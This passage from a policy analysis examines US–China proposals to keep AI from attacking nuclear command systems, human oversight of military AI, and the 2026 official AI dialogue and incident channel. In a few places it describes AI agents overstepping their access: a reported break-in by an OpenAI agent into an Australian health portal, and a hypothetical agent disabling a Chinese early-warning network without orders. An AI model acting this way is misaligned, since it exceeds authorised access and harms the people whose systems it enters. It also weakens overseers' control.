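A pledge would also need to define which systems it protects, but Sun Chenghao wrote in his reply to Sisson that it is often technically infeasible to distinguish conventional from nuclear delivery systems. He thought that trying to separate them might be impractical or even counterproductive, and preferred better ways of judging in real time whether a system's activation or failure signals a nuclear intention.

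Sun was responding to the crisis model and did not discuss Kahl's pledge, but entanglement is just as much of a problem for the pledge. If NC3 includes every shared satellite and network, the pledge would bar attacks on much of a modern military's communications, and a state could protect conventional forces by connecting them to nuclear ones. If NC3 includes only purely nuclear systems, the pledge would omit the shared ones, where an attacker with ordinary military aims is most likely to cause a misunderstanding. The governments could exchange lists of protected systems, but each could use the other's list to choose targets if the pledge broke down.

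Jiang recognised this difficulty in his earlier paper, noting that the nodes of an NC3 network may be widely distributed and include civilian and dual-use systems. He suggested that both sides explore how to identify and avoid dual-use nodes where an attack could cause misunderstanding, and he did not limit this to AI-enabled attacks. If the early-warning radar in the missile case also served conventional forces, this might be the only suggestion discussed here that would protect it. It would also require the most restraint from the two militaries in a war over Taiwan.

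Keeping AI out of NC3 altogether would reduce the danger, since attackers would have no AI system there to corrupt. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun calls a complete ban unrealistic and says the two sides should also consider AI's potential benefits. Jiang lists faster reactions, a better picture of the situation and greater resilience among these. A ban would also come late, because both countries already appear to be adopting the technology. Baptista and Chen cite Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China both appeared to be building more AI into their nuclear forces and the systems around them. Instead of a ban, Sun proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identifying the risks at each, and looking for red lines both governments could accept.

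Sun wants humans to supervise AI in nuclear command and control, and in his 2025 reply he accepts two ways of doing so. With a "human in the loop", the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a "human on the loop", it can act by itself while a person watches and may intervene. He was writing about a state's use of AI in its own forces. If the governments applied the same standard to attacks on the other side's NC3, having a human only on the loop would be incompatible with Sisson's rule, since the machine could start the attack. Sun also warned that a person nominally in or on the loop often does little more than give formal approval, with no real opportunity to step in. Authorisation under Sisson's rule could easily become the same kind of formality.

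### Red lines and mistrust

The Chinese replies of 2025 neither accepted nor rejected Kahl's pledge. Sun came closest to it in spirit when he called for the major powers to agree on categories of military AI that are strictly off-limits, but he did not specify the categories. By June 2026 he was recommending that the two governments deepen the principles they already shared and not rush into substantive military dialogue. He considered nuclear weapons too sensitive for much openness and thought that verification and trust were both lacking. He still supported unofficial expert discussions on whether human control could extend beyond nuclear weapons to other strategic systems.

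Xiao also wanted red lines, but to mark sensitive areas where the two countries cannot cooperate, rather than things that neither may do, as Sun and Jiang intended. Xiao's aim was to let the countries work together elsewhere without constantly arguing over the boundary. A red line around NC3 in Xiao's sense could have the opposite result from one in Sun and Jiang's, because the governments might avoid the subject altogether. Xiao did not suggest avoiding it, and cited the Lima statement as proof that security concerns need not prevent agreement on matters of existential importance. But Xiao thought that rebuilding basic trust was the only way forward, whereas Kahl hoped that measures like his could come before trust and make misperception less likely.

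The fate of an earlier proposal supports Xiao's caution. The 2021 report *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, a joint project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, covered cyberattacks in general, so it avoided the awkward question of whether an attacker had used AI. According to Jiang, the unofficial talks behind it called for attention to how cyber and nuclear risks are entangled, but their points "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes".

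Jiang describes very low trust between the two countries on cybersecurity. Washington accuses China of a series of hacking campaigns with "Typhoon" in their names, and in October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's national time service since 2022. Jiang also points to "left of launch", a long-standing American strategy of disabling enemy missiles before they can be fired, including by cutting off their command and control. If the United States keeps the option of using AI in such an operation against China, it cannot honestly sign Kahl's pledge. It could accept Sisson's rule without changing the strategy, as long as a person gave the order.

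Some Chinese experts therefore prefer to make attacks on NC3 less dangerous. Jiang reports their view that a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would simplify NC3 and reduce time pressure, because a state that does not plan to fire on warning can wait to find out whether the warning is real. Jiang himself recommends that each country review the safety of its own systems and build parallel ones, so that a single failure cannot disable them. Either government could do this without trusting the other, and it would give some protection against missiles and spies as well as AI.

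## What the official talks took up, 2025–2026

When Colin Kahl proposed his pledge in late 2025, the United States and China had no regular official talks on AI in which to consider it. Their delegations had met once, in Geneva in 2024, before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, mainly to calm a trade dispute. When Trump visited China in May 2026, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News.

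### AI joins the trade talks

The first session took place in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry, said on 24 September that the Chinese and US trade teams had just held their eighth round of consultations in the United States, and that the two sides had also held a first dialogue on AI under the same arrangement (Qin (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). He did not say who took part in the dialogue or which risks it covered.

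U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The two sides had agreed on a formal channel that would include an emergency hotline, and they hoped to reach a common view of major risks such as AI agents that escape control.

The governments could start quickly by using the trade talks, because the teams were already meeting. But trade officials don't command nuclear forces or military cyber units. They could relay a proposal about NC3, but they could hardly negotiate one without the armed forces.

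### The "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. The presidents finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The White House and China's State Council then each published a list of outcomes. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

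| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The new channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

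The two versions differ in substance only on the date, since "by November" would allow an earlier meeting. Neither passage mentions nuclear weapons or the armed forces. Both governments also promised a relationship of "strategic stability", but they used the phrase for their relations in general, not in its narrower nuclear sense.

Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and on 29 September he signed an order requiring the US government to use the term. The White House said that he and Xi had agreed on it (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that China respected the American wording, but went on using "artificial intelligence" in the same answer (CCTV News' *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026)).

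The difference in terms does little harm while the two sides are only exchanging views, but it would matter more in a pledge about NC3. "Super intelligence" suggests only the most advanced systems, and a much simpler program could corrupt the data in a warning network. The experts' glossaries had shown that the two countries can mean different things by the same term, "meaningful human control". In this case they use different terms, and neither term has a published definition.

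### What happened in Shenzhen

Before the November summit, officials and commentators described an agenda with no nuclear item. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a speech in New York on 10 November, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He also wanted them to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This wording could cover military uses, but he was speaking about AI in general.

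It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and talked about AI. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session, its participants or its agenda by early December. A caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri 2026), published on 24 November, still said the next dialogue was set for that month. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

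The presidents do seem to have discussed military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. If Bessent is right, this goes well beyond the leaders' commitment to human control in Lima, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

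So far, only the American side has made this claim. China's foreign ministry said Xi had called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Its account described no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same wording on nuclear weapons.

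In a separate joint declaration the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The three leaders set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

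### The proposals beside the outcomes

Baptista and Chen reported in September that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals from Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, and nothing published since appears to change that. But some of what the governments agreed to resembles what participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had suggested.

| Proposal | Closest official outcome by early December 2026 |
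|---|---|
| Kahl's non-interference pledge | None |
| Sisson's human-authorisation rule | The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described |
| Jiang's red line on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems | The same understanding |
| Jiang's red line on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | The Lima statement, which came first |
| Jiang's protections for energy, finance and healthcare | None |
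| Jiang's shared definition of "meaningful human control" | None |
| Jiang's military hotline | The AI incident channel, and work on military crisis communications |
| Kahl's definitions of accidental and unauthorised disruption | None |
| Qi Haotian's channel for checking dangerous anomalies | The AI incident channel, though its messages may be quite different |

Bessent's account comes closest to Sisson's rule. In one phrasing, he said humans must be involved in "any" military decision, which would mean AI could not start an attack on NC3 by itself. But he also told CNBC that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and a quiet intrusion into one warning network might not count as major. "Involved" is also weaker than Sisson's requirement that a human initiate the attack, since an officer who glanced at a screen could count as involved.

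Even on its broadest reading, the understanding would not prevent an attack that a person orders. Of these proposals, only Kahl's pledge clearly would, and it has no official counterpart. This is what one would expect if governments more readily accept limits that require them to give up little.

### An alert about an attack on NC3

Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A week after the speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running. But in November, Bessent spoke only of an agreement to establish it.

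If an American AI agent followed a shared connection into a Chinese early-warning network and began to disable it without orders, the Americans would first have to notice. That may take a long time, judging from a case that CCTV News described. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026. The company discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September. A military unit might watch its agents more closely, but an intrusion into NC3 could cause a crisis within hours.

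The Americans would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Their message would need to reach someone with influence over China's nuclear forces. If it went to the commerce ministry, officials there would have to persuade the military to take it seriously while commanders were looking at a damaged warning system. The commanders would also have to decide whether to believe it, though they could at least check whether the intrusion had stopped.

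None of this would help much if Chinese radars already showed incoming missiles and leaders had minutes to respond. The channel would be more useful in the days before, when technicians had found an intruder but nobody had reported a launch. An early explanation might then persuade China not to disperse its weapons or loosen its launch procedures.

A government that had ordered the attack would have no reason to send an honest alert. The victim could ask for an explanation, but only by revealing which intrusion it had found. Similarly, an intelligence agency that lost control of an agent inside Chinese NC3 could warn Beijing only by admitting that it had spied there. So the channel is mainly useful for accidents that a government is willing to admit.

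Beijing also may not use a hotline when it matters. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for dialogue. If Beijing will talk only when it approves of Washington's behaviour, a hotline is most likely to fail during a serious dispute.

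One reply is that a written alert does not require anyone to take a call. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, carried encrypted written messages, not phone calls. Chinese officials could read an alert and act on it without appearing to negotiate. But if they did not answer, the Americans would not know whether they had believed it.

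Kelly and colleagues argue for making communication a habit before the first AI crisis. Regular alerts about minor incidents could help, since each side would learn who reads the messages and how reliable they are. The governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). For an attack on NC3, a line between the two militaries would probably be more useful than one between civilian ministries, though it would have the same problem if Beijing refused to answer.

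### Where the incident channel came from

The governments are unlikely to have taken the idea for the incident channel from Jiang's hotline proposal, although the proposal appeared in the same month as the agreement on the channel. Rudd said the two sides had reached an agreement in principle in May, four months before Reuters reported the proposal.

As early as October 2020, participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue broadly agreed that the two countries should build a mechanism for managing AI-related crises, and in 2025 Kahl suggested procedures for reporting unintended effects. Officials could have taken the idea from the dialogue, but also from the Cold War or from AI companies. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told CCTV that "we" had discussed whether something like a "red telephone" was possible. Because the idea is fairly obvious and has so many possible sources,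 the resemblance between the dialogue's proposals and the official talks is weak evidence of influence.

There is some evidence of contact between the unofficial and official talks. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to CCTV, drew on conversations with a core participant in US–China Track II talks and with people connected to the Chinese negotiating side. It does not name the participant or the dialogue, or attribute any of its recommendations to that person. The commentary shows that someone from Track II helped shape what a state-linked outlet told Chinese readers about the coming talks, but not that this person influenced the talks themselves.

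Brookings continued its own work after the summit, and in October it hosted a discussion of practical steps for the official dialogue. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered the event. Xiao Qian had defended Track II work as a way to discuss questions that governments were not ready for. By October the governments were ready to discuss AI incidents but lacked details, such as which incidents to report and how quickly. They were still not ready to discuss attacks on NC3.

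### How much the official talks should cover

Some commentators want the official talks to concentrate on technical risks that both countries share. Yuyuan Tantian recommended three subjects for November:

1. A common way to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control.
2. Rules for reporting incidents: which ones, how soon, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report.
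3. A place for AI governance within wider US–China exchanges, with more countries having a say.

Abiri also focused on civilian technology, proposing that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Sun Chenghao had made a similar but more cautious argument in June, advising the governments to deepen principles they already shared and not to rush into substantive military talks.

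The argument for a narrow agenda is fairly strong. Each government would gain if the other tested its models properly, and neither would have to reveal how its nuclear forces work. Progress on incidents might also build some of the trust that military measures require. Demanding a pledge on NC3 early could use up the few meetings available, especially if the participants had no authority to discuss it.

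Kahl, Sisson and Jiang all want the governments to take up military measures, and a recent American mistake supports their case. CNN reported in September, according to CCTV News, that US forces had prepared to intercept and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly listed its cargo as nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer looked into the report and found that the error came from a chatbot an analyst had used. No model had escaped control, so an agenda built around runaway agents could easily leave out such cases. If the ship had been Chinese and US forces had boarded it, the two countries would have had a military crisis caused by AI.

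Some military measures may be politically easier for the United States than civilian ones. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. That objection would apply to strict duties for developers, but not to a promise not to use AI against NC3, because the promise would not restrict any company. Resistance to the promise would come from the armed forces instead.

The two positions are compatible if technical risks go to the AI dialogue and military ones go elsewhere. The governments' work on military crisis communications and the promised three-way dialogue on nuclear risks are the beginnings of such an arrangement. But an AI-enabled attack on NC3 could still be neglected because it falls partly under all three channels. Trade officials could leave it to the militaries, and the militaries could leave it to the nuclear dialogue, which has no stated mandate to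 discuss AI.

Russia's presence in the nuclear dialogue could make agreement easier or harder. Jake Sullivan thought Beijing had hesitated before Lima partly because agreeing with Washington would separate it from Moscow. China could avoid choosing between them in a three-way forum, but only if Russia accepted the kind of language it had opposed elsewhere. Putin said the Shenzhen declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.
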